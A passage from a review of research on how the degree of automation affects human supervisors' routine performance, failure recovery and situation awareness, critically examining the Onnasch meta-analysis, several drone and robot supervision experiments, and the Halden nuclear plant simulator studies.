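They then ranked the conditions within each study by degree of automation, with manual performance at 0, the least automated system at 1, and so on. This way they did not have to decide how much more automated one system was than another.

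Few of the studies reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the outcomes too. If two conditions differed significantly, the better one got the higher rank. If they didn't, they tied. For each study, the researchers then calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which measures how well two rankings agree. With the usual correction for ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / √(P × U)

Here P is the number of pairs of conditions, and U is the number of those pairs that differ on the outcome. C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition has the higher outcome, and D is the number in which it has the lower one. A τ of 1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, and a τ of −1 means it fell with every step. They then averaged τ across studies and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

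| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average τ | Results of individual studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no trend, 1 worse |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no trend, 2 higher |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 no trend, 1 better |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no trend, 2 better |

Onnasch and colleagues thought that these results confirmed the lumberjack effect "fairly conclusively", though they were more cautious about awareness.

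The evidence for better routine performance is strong. The evidence on awareness is much weaker, with six of the 11 studies showing either no trend or an improvement. The average only just reached statistical significance, and only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. Wickens (2021), who helped carry out the meta-analysis, called the effect on awareness weak in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, and added that its correlation with the degree of automation does not necessarily show causation.

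The measures also limit what the results show about monitoring. The failure measure covers complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. It therefore shows how well they resumed the work, not whether they would have noticed a subtle fault while the machine kept running. The awareness measure is more relevant to monitoring because it includes errors such as overlooking a problem that the automation had failed to report. But it combines those errors with factual questions and self-ratings, and the air traffic controllers' self-ratings show that these measures can give very different results.

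Ranking manual control as 0 creates another problem. Suppose a study compares manual control with three automated systems, and people are most aware when they work by hand and equally aware with all three systems. Awareness differs in only three of the six pairs of conditions, the ones that include manual control, so τ = −3/√(6 × 3), or about −0.71. That looks like a strong negative effect of more automation, even though awareness was the same whichever automated system people used.

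The averages combine the effect of switching from acting to watching with the effect of differences between automated systems, so a negative average could come entirely from the switch. I don't think it does, because some of the studies found differences between automated systems.

### The boundary between analysis and decisions

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. The number of tasks, the participants' experience and the type of display made no detectable difference. The trade-off did seem stronger when the automation crossed from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six studies with systems on both sides of this boundary, the average correlation with routine performance was +0.68, compared with +0.51 overall, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34.

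Their explanation is that people remember and understand a situation better when they have to choose what to do about it. So they advised designers to keep people involved in decisions and actions wherever manual takeover is a serious concern. They also doubted Endsley and Kiris's case for intermediate levels of automation, because every increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

However, only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 is based on just two correlations, −0.82 and −1. Both studies came from Onnasch, Manzey and a colleague. The boundary may well be real, but two studies from one group can't establish how much it matters.

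Wickens also describes a study he ran with Li and others, which is one of the 18 but not one of those six. People in Michigan moved a simulated robotic arm, of the kind that NASA uses in space, towards a target while avoiding obstacles. They steered by hand, steered by hand with an orange line showing the correct path, or let an autopilot follow the line. After several hours of practice, they completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning that normally sounded near obstacles failed too.

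When the guidance was correct, people did better with the line than without it, and best with the autopilot. When the guidance was wrong, the autopilot group did worst at keeping the arm away from the table and other hazards. The line gave most of the autopilot's benefits with little extra loss of performance on the failed trial.

This matches the proposed boundary, since the line helps with analysis and the autopilot takes the action. But people with the line were still steering, while people with the autopilot were only watching. The same is true of the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues. Operators often stop acting and only watch when a system crosses the boundary, which may explain the sharp drop there. If so, the boundary matters a great deal to a designer deciding whether a person should steer, but much less to one choosing between two systems that a person will only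 watch.

Wickens also offers a model of why people miss failures, based on where they look. The chance of looking at a display depends on four things:

P(look) = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how conspicuous the display is, effort is how hard it is to move one's gaze to it, expectancy is how likely something is to happen there, and value is the importance of the task it serves. People have less reason to expect anything to happen on displays that reliable automation handles, so they are likely to look at those displays less, particularly if they are off to one side. According to Wickens, the model accurately predicted how much of the harm in the robotic arm experiment came from monitoring failures.

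On this model, if a more autonomous system and a less autonomous one fail equally often, a supervisor should look at them about equally often, unless something else also differs.

### Students, short sessions and frequent failures

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone else, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that the lack of real operators in complex settings is a drawback. Whether the effect holds for such operators is still disputed.

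Experience could change the results in either direction. A professional knows which readings matter and may notice a fault that a student would miss. But a student who has just learned the task has no skill built up over years to lose, so these experiments can't show what happens to an expert who stops practising for years. The two studies with air traffic controllers suggest that expertise alone doesn't prevent the loss of awareness. However, those controllers were new to watching traffic they didn't direct, and Metzger and Parasuraman thought that people with experience of less structured airspace might cope better.

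The sessions were also short. Participants in the gauge experiment spent a total of two hours with the computer, and the controllers' scenarios lasted half an hour each. That is enough time for a vigilance decrement to develop, but not for supervisors to form habits or learn a system's weaknesses. None of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis gave people practice with automation failures before the first real one, although earlier research had found that such practice changes how people work with automation.

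Failures were far more frequent than in most real systems. In the gauge experiment, the more reliable computer missed a fault every five minutes on average, and the less reliable one about every 86 seconds. A supervisor of a mature system may wait weeks for a failure. Nobody in the experiment faced rare failures, so the similar results for the two computers don't rule out that rarity harms monitoring.

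Frequent failures also change what an experiment measures. Wickens argues that people respond worst to the first failure, because it takes them completely by surprise. After a few more, they know what can go wrong and watch for it. The robotic arm experiment deals with this by giving each person a single failure after a long run of success. But each participant then supplies only one result, so researchers need many people to detect a modest difference between two systems. A few hours without a failure are also a poor substitute for the months a real supervisor may go without one before having to step in.

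## Experiments that vary autonomy in supervised vehicles and robots

Many of the laboratory experiments changed the person's role and the machine's autonomy at the same time. A cleaner test would compare two groups who only watch, one supervising a less autonomous vehicle and the other a more autonomous one, and measure awareness, trust and how often each group noticed that something had gone wrong. None of the five experiments below does all of this. Four of them vary how much the software does, but the operators have other work besides watching. In the fifth, people only watch, but the level of autonomy stays the same.

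### Handing over one task of several

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, put one person in charge of a simulated drone and a ground robot on a reconnaissance mission. In five minutes, the operator had to identify 20 targets in the drone's camera view, each within six seconds, and respond each of the seven times the robot stopped. The operator also had to acknowledge radio calls and press a key whenever an icon on the map moved.

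Sixteen young adults each completed 12 of these missions. In four missions, they did everything by hand. In another four, software took over target identification halfway through. In the remaining four, the software took over at the same point only if the operator had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far. The researchers measured awareness by asking yes-or-no questions over the radio during the missions, such as whether the robot had needed a new route or whether enemy troops were in a certain sector.

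The table gives results for the second half of the mission, except for workload, which people rated once at the end.

| | By hand | Software always takes over | Software takes over if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Not having to identify targets clearly seems to have freed operators' attention. They noticed more of what was happening elsewhere and answered more of their radio calls.

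People working by hand answered only 30 percent of the awareness questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. They were probably busy and left many questions unanswered. If so, part of the improvement came from having time to answer rather than from knowing more. In a preliminary experiment without any automation, a different group of 16 people answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, matching the best result in the table.

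The gap between the two automated conditions is also hard to explain. In one condition the software was supposed to take over only if needed, but it did so in 60 of 64 missions, at the same halfway point as in the other condition. Operators therefore got almost the same help in both, yet they noticed 58 percent of the map changes in the as-needed condition and 43 percent in the other. Parasuraman and colleagues see this as a benefit of fitting the help to the operator, but that can explain only the missions in which the help differed. If two nearly identical treatments can differ by 15 points, the other differences in the table are probably imprecise as well. The difference between working by hand and having the software is larger and appears on several measures, so it is more likely to be real.

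In the preliminary experiment, the ground robot's status bar flashed when the robot stopped and needed help. People noticed only 13 percent of the map changes that happened during these stops, compared with 35 percent of those that happened while they were working on the drone's targets. A robot's need for help can apparently distract its supervisor from other events. A more autonomous robot that stopped less often would cause fewer of these distractions, although the experiment did not vary the number of stops to test this.

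The researchers told operators to monitor the software's results but don't describe any mistakes for the operators to find. So the experiment shows that people knew more about the battlefield when they had less to do, but not whether they would have noticed if the software had labeled a friendly vehicle as an enemy.

### A second step up in autonomy

An experiment must compare at least two levels of automation to show what happens when a system becomes more capable. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested two levels in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*. Thirty people from the Orlando area each commanded a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. They had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart and change the route when they received reports of danger or met an obstacle. Meanwhile, they watched camera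 views all around their own vehicle and clicked on any armed civilians.

Everyone did this three times, for around half an hour each time. They worked once by hand, once with a software agent called RoboLeader that kept the vehicles the right distance apart, and once with a version of RoboLeader that also proposed new routes (the order varied between people). The researchers call this last version fully autonomous, but the operator still had to approve each route change.

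| | By hand | RoboLeader keeps distances | RoboLeader also proposes routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 55% | 65% | 64% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 71% | 76% | 77% |
| Workload (0–100) | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Mission time spent looking at camera views | 60% | 80% | 80% |

The last row adds up the eye-tracking figures for the separate camera views. When RoboLeader took over the spacing, operators looked at the map for about half as long and used the freed time to watch the cameras, where they found more threats.

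The second step also reduced workload, but operators looked at the cameras no more than before, found no more threats and scored about the same on awareness. They did not put any effort they saved on planning routes into monitoring, perhaps because they were already looking at the cameras about as much as they could. Wright and colleagues suspect that some operators had become less engaged.

To measure awareness, the researchers blanked the screen five times in each session and asked a question. The differences in the table could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), but the researchers still describe RoboLeader as improving awareness in their discussion.

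They base part of this on differences in spatial orientation, the ability to imagine facing another direction. They tested all the participants and split them into two halves by score. Working by hand, the higher-scoring half answered 84 percent of the awareness questions correctly and the lower-scoring half 57 percent. With either version of RoboLeader, the lower-scoring half nearly caught up, while the higher-scoring half did not improve. The higher-scoring half also detected fewer threats with the more autonomous version than with the less autonomous one.

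This is thin evidence that automation helps people who struggle and can hinder people who don't. Each half had only 15 people, and the better half already got more than four of the five questions right, so they had little room to improve. A second test of spatial ability, in which people compared rotated cubes, showed no such pattern for awareness or for detecting threats. The researchers also looked at gaming experience and at how well people thought they could control their attention. When researchers compare this many traits and outcomes, a few will differ by chance, and the p-value of 0.03 for the awareness result is not low enough to rule that out.

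The researchers also measured trust, but only for the most autonomous version, and with a questionnaire that mixed trust with ease of use. People's scores had no detectable relation to how many threats they found. Without scores for the less autonomous version, we can't tell whether trust and performance become more closely related as autonomy increases. There was also little reason for trust to affect performance, because the researchers describe no failures by RoboLeader that a suspicious operator could have caught by checking its work.

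### Supervising drones that fly themselves

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) come closer to comparing one supervisor with another. Each operator oversaw four simulated drones that flew their own routes to a series of targets, and kept the plan up to date as orders changed and new threats appeared. Everyone worked two half-hour sessions, a quiet one with 7 changes to the plan and a busy one with 13.

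The operators had one of four kinds of help:

- "Manual" operators read the schedule from a table and told the drones when to arm and fire.
- "Passive" operators also had a timeline of the mission.
- "Active" operators had a timeline on which the computer predicted busy periods, and it suggested ways to relieve them.
- "Super active" operators had a computer that armed and fired by itself, and they had 30 seconds to stop it.

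The researchers treat these as four levels of automation, but the timeline changes the display, and the predictions largely do too. Only the super active computer took over an action that operators otherwise performed themselves.

Operators with the super active computer had the least time in which at least one drone was waiting for a command or doing something useless. In the busy session, they also had higher overall mission scores than the active group, but not reliably higher than the manual or passive groups. The active group did worst. When the display showed them trouble far ahead, they tried to perfect the schedules of all four drones at once and got overwhelmed.

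Much of the waiting seems to have happened because operators didn't realise that a drone needed them. The researchers attributed 63 percent of waiting in the quiet session and 72 percent in the busy session to this lost awareness. They counted any waiting when the operator was neither dealing with the drone nor finishing another job first, so the figures may include some delays with other causes. The type of automation had no significant effect on this kind of waiting (p = 0.14).

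The researchers also tried to measure awareness directly, in two ways. During each session they sent the operator 12 questions in a chat window, such as how many targets were due in the next five minutes. They also rated awareness using observers' records of what operators did. The two methods gave conflicting results, so the researchers discarded the questions and kept the rating.

On this rating, super active operators appeared to understand the current situation better than the others. But the part of the rating that produced this result measures how long drones waited at a target because the operator had lost track of them, and how much damage they took from flying through threat areas. A computer that fires on time prevents much of this waiting even if the operator has forgotten about the drone, so the rating partly reflects the computer's timing. The questions would have been a fairer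 test. Even with this advantage for super active operators, the overall rating did not differ significantly between the types of automation (p = 0.11).

Automatic firing also did not clearly free up operators' attention. Super active operators took about as long to answer chat messages as manual operators did, and longer than the passive and active groups. Mitchell and colleagues think the super active operators had to work harder to keep track of what the drones were doing because they no longer gave the commands.

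### The strikes on friendly targets

The numbers don't support the study's most alarming finding, that operators with the highest level of automation destroyed more friendly targets. The executive summary presents this as a tradeoff for their otherwise good performance. Such a result would fit the lumberjack effect very well.

These strikes happened when a drone attacked a target that new orders had removed from the list. A red message and a sound alerted the operator each time orders removed a target. Across the 12 participants there were eight wrongful strikes, one in the quiet session and seven in the busy one. The differences between levels of automation were not significant (p = 0.88), and the researchers ranked the manual and super active levels as joint worst.

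Each level had only three people, and each of them had roughly three chances to make this mistake in the busy session, so one inattentive person could have changed the ranking.

The idea behind the measure is still a good one. A manual operator has to give a command to destroy the wrong target, but a super active operator can destroy it by doing nothing, because the computer carries out the old plan unless someone changes or stops it in time. The second mistake is a failure of monitoring, and a supervisor's job is to prevent it. The experiment needed many more operators, but it is the only one described so far in which a more autonomous system could do harm if its supervisor missed a change.

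### A pilot that failed without warning

The automation in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* sometimes malfunctioned, though the researchers apparently hadn't planned this. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues recruited 28 people to work as analysts in a simulated patrol aircraft flown by an automated pilot. The analysts had to find armed enemy ships hidden among fishing and cargo ships. The aircraft took damage whenever it flew into the danger zone around an enemy ship.

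The less autonomous pilot followed a fixed search pattern. If the pattern led into a danger zone, the analyst had to redirect the aircraft. The more autonomous pilot avoided the zones itself. Each analyst flew with both pilots, with few ships and with many.

To stay out of the zones, the more autonomous pilot repeatedly solved a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − û‖² subject to ḣᵢ ≥ −αᵢ(hᵢ) for every enemy ship i

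Here û is the steering command the pilot would give if there were no danger, and u is the command it actually gives. The quantity hᵢ is positive outside ship i's zone and zero at its edge, and ḣᵢ is its rate of change. The function αᵢ is zero when hᵢ is zero, so at the edge of the zone hᵢ can't decrease and the aircraft can't enter. Farther out, the aircraft may approach the zone, but the limit on how fast it can do so tightens as it gets closer. The pilot gives the command closest to û that stays within all these limits.

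The method needs at least one such command, but sometimes there wasn't one when danger zones overlapped or several ships closed in together. The pilot then flew on into a danger zone without warning. This happened in the sessions with many ships, when the analyst was also busiest identifying them. Failures in other systems may cluster in the same way, since a crowded scene can be hard for both the software and the supervisor.

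When there were few ships, the aircraft took almost no damage with either pilot. When there were many, the more autonomous pilot reduced damage and made results more consistent, although missions took longer. On a combined score for damage and time from 0 to 1, the middle half of participants' scores spanned 0.163 with the less autonomous pilot and 0.057 with the more autonomous one.

When the more autonomous pilot failed, analysts who didn't redirect the aircraft took damage, and a few of them scored unusually badly. Agbeyibor and colleagues describe this as relying too much on the pilot. That is plausible, but they don't report how many failures the analysts caught in time, so we don't know what share the analysts missed. The less autonomous pilot has no comparable figure because it never tried to avoid danger and so couldn't fail at it.

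Greater autonomy also seemed to reduce awareness. After each session, analysts answered a question about what they had seen. The type of pilot made no difference when there were few ships, but when there were many, 70.3 percent passed with the less autonomous pilot and 44.4 percent with the more autonomous one. These percentages match 19 and 12 people out of 27, a difference of seven, and the researchers report no test of whether it could be due to chance.

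The questions may also have differed in difficulty. In the researchers' examples from the busy sessions, analysts who had flown with the less autonomous pilot had to say how many red targets had appeared, while those with the more autonomous pilot had to name the quadrant with the fewest ships. An analyst looking for enemy ships has a reason to keep a rough count of them, but no particular reason to remember which area had the fewest ships. If these examples are typical, the measured drop in awareness might have appeared even if both groups knew the same amount.

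Eye tracking showed that analysts looked at their control station just as much with either pilot, so if their awareness did fall, it wasn't simply because they looked at the station less. They may have taken in less from the same amount of looking, as the air traffic controllers did when they only watched. But the station showed the ships as well as the aircraft's route, so an analyst could have stopped checking the route while still looking at the station.

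The researchers asked about trust only at the end, after people had flown with both pilots. Most said that in real life they would let such a pilot handle general navigation but not fly close to enemy ships. Those who had experienced a failure said that it had lowered their trust, which the researchers call calibration. Losing some trust in a pilot that fails silently is sensible, but the researchers would have had to compare trust with how often the pilot failed to show that it was well calibrated. As with RoboLeader, there are no separate trust scores for the two levels of autonomy, so trust at each level can't be related to performance.

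### Watching and nothing else

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment whose participants, unlike the operators above, only watched and could not intervene. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone, both fully autonomous. About ten seconds into each trial, the vehicle entered a hazard zone, where up to three other vehicles converged on it from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. The observer had roughly three seconds to take this in. Participants then reported what they had perceived and rated their awareness and workload.

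Participants rated their awareness lower when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the car. Autonomy can't be the reason, because neither vehicle needed any help. The drone was probably harder to monitor because there was more space to keep track of. Threats could come from eight positions on the ground for the car and from 14 positions at three heights for the drone.

These were SART self-ratings, which are lower when participants rate the task as more demanding, so part of the drop reflects higher demand. But participants also rated their understanding lower for the drone, so demand doesn't explain the whole difference.

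This result suggests that comparing supervisors of existing systems can be misleading. For example, a company could find that people watching its highly autonomous drones are less aware than people watching its less autonomous delivery robots, and blame the autonomy when the cause is that drones move in three dimensions.

The experiment provides little evidence about long periods of monitoring. The hazard always came soon after the start, so participants had no time to get bored or to begin trusting the vehicle to operate unsupervised. The danger came from other vehicles, and Wang and colleagues did not set out to test whether people can notice a fault in the automation.

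### What a direct test would take

In most of these experiments, researchers asked participants mainly about the surroundings, such as enemy troops or ships, and much less about whether the software was working properly. An operator whose software identifies the targets may know more about the map but less about whether the identifications are correct. A direct test of monitoring would therefore need questions about both, as well as failures that participants could catch.

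It would also need many more people, especially if each of them faces only one failure, as in the robotic arm experiment. If p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of people who would catch the failure with each system, and p̄ is their average, a standard estimate of the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 50 percent of people would catch the failure with one system and 80 percent with the other, a test needs about 40 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If the shares are 50 and 60 percent, it needs almost 390 per group. The experiments above had between 12 and 30 participants in total.

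A test with 390 people per group is feasible, though. Agbeyibor and colleagues paid each participant $50 for two and a half hours. At that rate, paying 780 people would cost $39,000, and testing them would take 1,950 simulator hours, about a year of full-time use.

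## Simulator studies with professional plant operators

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from students. Licensed nuclear operators are harder to recruit, and few laboratories have a full-plant simulator. The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, had both. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) describe an experiment in which operators' measured awareness rose as a computer took over more of their work. They concluded that the lumberjack effect may not hold in complex work, but critics have since disputed nearly every part of the experiment.

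### A stuck valve at four degrees of automation

Nuclear operators do much of their work from procedures, which list what to check and what to do at each step. A computerised procedure system puts the steps on a screen and can carry out some of them itself. Eight three-operator crews each worked through four scenarios, one by hand and one at each of three increasing degrees of automation.

Each scenario began with a routine test that took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves, which operate the plant's pressure relief valves, and checked that the relief valves had closed again. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The automation couldn't continue because the plant wasn't in the state required for the next step. The crew was supposed to notice the problem and close a block valve instead.

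Then another fault, such as a leak in the turbine hall, required the plant to use its relief system. A crew that didn't close the block valve quickly risked losing coolant and letting the temperature fall too fast. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves again and brought back the same problem. The four scenarios used different valves and disturbances, and the experimenters randomly assigned the scenarios to the degrees of automation.

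The design combines two comparisons, one between acting and watching and one between less and more autonomy. The table shows the results. F is the ratio of the variation between the four conditions to the variation that remains after accounting for differences between people.

| Outcome | As automation increased | F(3,63) | Share of variation (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | 2.68 | 0.11 |
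| Operators' ratings of their out-of-the-loop difficulty | Worse | 5.12 | 0.20 |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse | 14.69 | 0.41 |
| Workload | No significant change | | |
| Performance after the valve failed | No significant change | | |

The F values come from Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides that dates the experiment to 2002 and presents it as one of four older studies they had reanalysed. The last column follows from the F values:

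η² = 3F / (3F + 63)

The slides give 0.30 for awareness, not 0.11. Jamieson and Skraaning explain in a footnote to *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the larger figure comes from a different test. That test looks only for a steady rise across the four degrees, and it gave a p-value of 0.01. The general test, which looks for any difference between the conditions, gave 0.05. Looking for a steady rise is reasonable, since the lumberjack effect predicts a steady fall, but the published figures for the operators' ratings come from the general test. On that test, automation had a larger effect on how operators rated their difficulties than on their measured awareness.

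The test's 63 error degrees of freedom match 22 people each working in all four conditions (21 × 3), so the researchers seem to have analysed operators individually. But members of a crew see the same events and talk to each other, so their scores aren't independent. If the eight crews were the unit of analysis and F stayed at 2.68, the p-value would be about 0.07, though averaging the scores within each crew would probably change F too. The evidence that awareness rose is therefore suggestive but not strong.

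### What the awareness score measures

The researchers measured awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, operators rated each of eight plant parameters from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important) for how much it had mattered to the course of events. Plant experts had decided in advance which parameters were important, and the researchers scored each rating only as agreeing or disagreeing with the experts.

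This avoided freezing the simulator, which interrupts a crew's work. Halden researchers had previously used eye tracking to check whether operators looked at the displays that mattered in a scenario. In two studies, the eye-tracking scores correlated moderately with answers to questions asked during freezes, but scoring the recordings by hand took too long. IPAQ was meant to measure the same focus on what matters with less work. The correlations support the eye-tracking measure but don't show that IPAQ works.

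Wickens and colleagues object that IPAQ partly measures general knowledge of the plant. Such knowledge is unlikely to have created a difference between the conditions, because every operator worked at all four degrees of automation and prior knowledge should have raised all four scores. It could, however, have hidden a difference.

Their other, more serious objection to IPAQ is that an operator may know that a valve's position is critical without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. The test operator in Tempe surely knew that pedestrians were important, but she didn't know that one was in front of the car. IPAQ covers part of comprehension but leaves out the current values that a supervisor needs to notice a failure. The experiment therefore doesn't show that operators with more automation knew the plant's state better.

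Endsley added that IPAQ came too late. By the end of a scenario, the crew had met the stuck valve three times, so a good score might mean that they had understood the problem all along or had only just worked it out. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that experienced operators keep a running picture of events, and that the valve was a recurring problem rather than an isolated event they had to recall. Their reply is a fair defence of the operators' memory, but it doesn't establish when they understood the problem, and a few minutes can matter in an emergency.

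Endsley also called IPAQ unvalidated. The two researchers replied that nobody has properly validated any awareness measure for process control, and that Onnasch's meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures. They have a point, since critics who accept a loose measure when it shows awareness falling should also accept one when it shows awareness rising. But this makes the evidence on both sides less certain and doesn't make IPAQ a better measure. Endsley's remaining objection, that the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped, was mistaken because those intervals include differences between people, which the test removes by comparing each operator with themselves.

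If awareness did rise, it may be because automation freed the operators' attention. Endsley thought a gain unsurprising in an experiment where operators had no competing task, because automation leaves them time to take in more information. Jamieson and Skraaning insisted that the crews did have competing work, since problems accumulated and they had to handle several at once. The two accounts can be reconciled because these problems were in the same plant, so any attention that automation freed from the procedure could go to the parameters that IPAQ covered. A supervisor who uses the freed time for an unrelated job might gain no awareness.

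### Was the stuck valve an automation failure?

Wickens and colleagues argue that only the plant failed in this experiment, not the procedure system. They say that in a proper test of the lumberjack effect, the procedure system would suddenly stop working, suggest a wrong step or leave out a critical fact. A more capable procedure system that keeps working, they add, might well make a plant fault easier to manage.

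Endsley, otherwise one of the experiment's sharpest critics, disagreed with them on this point and considered the stuck valve representative of many real automation failures. Jamieson and Skraaning likewise argue that automation often fails because something it depends on fails. One of their examples is Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, in which a sensor fed the automation wrong information.

For the crew, the distinction between plant and automation may matter little, since the system had stopped helping and they had to act. But the aircraft's automation kept acting on bad information, whereas the procedure system in the experiment stopped because the plant wasn't ready for the next step, which at least gave the crew a reason to look for a fault. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how crews cope when automation gets stuck, but very little about whether they would notice it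 quietly doing the wrong thing.

Jamieson and Skraaning's own papers show that the event is hard to classify. In their 2018 table, they list what appears to be the same performance result under routine performance and leave the column for performance after a failure empty. But in their 2020 paper, they present performance in these scenarios as failure performance and say they had no measure of routine performance.

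Wickens and colleagues also object to the lack of a measure of routine performance. This objection holds, because we can't detect a trade-off without measuring what the automation achieves when it works. If the more automated versions brought little benefit, there may have been little reason to expect a drawback. The objection doesn't undermine the awareness result, though, because researchers can test whether awareness falls as automation increases without knowing how well the crews performed in routine operation.

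### Eight crews and a familiar fault

Wickens and colleagues also point out that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in failure performance. By a standard calculation, a comparison of two conditions with eight crews has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is larger than one standard deviation of the differences between crews, which is a big effect. So more automation could have made crews noticeably slower to deal with the valve without producing a significant result.

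In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer the criticisms and stand by their conclusions. To address the sample size, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and they put the power of the enlarged analysis at 0.94. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, so 0.94 is reassuring only if the assumed effect was small enough to be realistic. The extra data make a large loss of performance less likely. A confidence interval would have been more useful to designers, because it would show how large a loss is still consistent with the data.

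Endsley also pointed out that every scenario had a relief valve that stuck open, so crews probably expected trouble after the first one. The researchers replied that the fix was far from obvious, since some crews found it late, some tried less productive approaches and some never solved the problem. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but crews could have expected the valve to stick and still not known what to do about it. People seem to respond worst to the first failure, so the experiment may have missed the moment when a highly automated system does the most harm. Looking only at each crew's first scenario wouldn't help, because that would leave about two crews for each degree of automation.

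Practice might also have affected the comparison. Jamieson and Skraaning randomised the order of the conditions, which they correctly say satisfies the requirements of their design. But with only eight crews, chance could have placed the more automated conditions later, when the operators had already learned which parameters mattered. A balanced design could have put each of the four conditions in each position twice, which the researchers conceded would have been good practice.

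### What the operators thought

Operators reported more difficulty with the procedures as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed this too easily. The ratings dealt directly with out-of-the-loop problems and were statistically clearer than the rise in awareness.

According to the reply, people might rate automation badly because it is new to them, they dislike it or they sense what the experimenter expects. The reply also described the lumberjack effect as a prediction about operators' performance, not their feelings.

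Unlike the air traffic controllers, who lost awareness without noticing, the plant operators reported difficulty that didn't show in their results. They may have compensated by working harder, but the researchers found no sign of the increase in workload this should have caused. The operators' ratings don't prove that performance suffered, but they give designers a reason to investigate what the operators found so difficult, especially in a plant where crews will use the system for years.

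### Two earlier searches for the same problem

Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe an earlier procedure experiment, also from 2002, on a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. More automation made routine performance more efficient (F(2,10) = 6.80) and had no detectable effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. But the experiment is too weak to show that automation had no drawbacks. The statistics imply that only six people took part. Most were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they didn't have to use the procedure system. The original report recommended more sensitive measures.

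In the other study, from 2009, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent power and did basic monitoring along the way. Operators stepped in when something failed. The experiment was mainly about displays, staffing and scenario complexity, but Jamieson and Skraaning used it to look for moments when operators were out of the loop.

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for events in which crews fell out of the loop, starting with unusually poor scores for awareness and performance. They also used video, simulator logs, interviews and a plant expert who pressed a button whenever the crew seemed out of the loop. Experts then reviewed the candidate events and kept 17 probable ones for closer analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the losses they had expected under high automation were absent.

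This is useful because the automation ran most of the plant, as a highly autonomous system would. But everyone in the study worked with high automation, so it can't show whether crews would have done better with less. The search also relied partly on outliers, and that part would miss a slight loss of awareness shared by every operator. The operators had never worked with automation that took control of a whole plant, so they may have watched it more closely than they would after a year.

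### Whether complex work has a degree of automation

The wider dispute is over what to conclude from a few studies with mixed results. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the four studies in Onnasch's meta-analysis whose participants were not students. Three of them measured awareness, and none found a trend as automation increased. Routine performance improved in one of the four, got worse in another and showed no trend in the other two.

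Endsley replied that these were mostly very small studies. One had six participants, and another had three people at each degree of automation. In a third, 20 air traffic controllers did better with a conflict-detection aid when it worked (p = 0.01) and tended to do worse with it than without it when it was unreliable (p = 0.14). Studies this small often show no trend even when the effect is real. The studies therefore offer little evidence for or against the lumberjack effect in complex work, and a trend with p = 0.14 shouldn't count as confirmation.

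Endsley also argued that the effect is probabilistic, so a few contrary studies can't refute it. She pointed to real accidents in which experienced pilots lost awareness while automation flew. Jamieson and Skraaning held that the model makes universal predictions, and that its supporters should either demonstrate them in realistic settings or say where they don't apply. Endsley is right that more automation can increase a risk without causing harm every time, but a probabilistic claim can be tested only if its supporters specify roughly how much the risk grows and under what conditions. Accident reports can't be used to estimate that increase, because they leave out the flights on which pilots noticed the problem in time.

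Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic objection that complex work may not have a single degree of automation. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that had given their pilots a fixed ranking of automation levels. Several of the airlines dropped the ranking after some experience with it, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that don't fit a single ranking.

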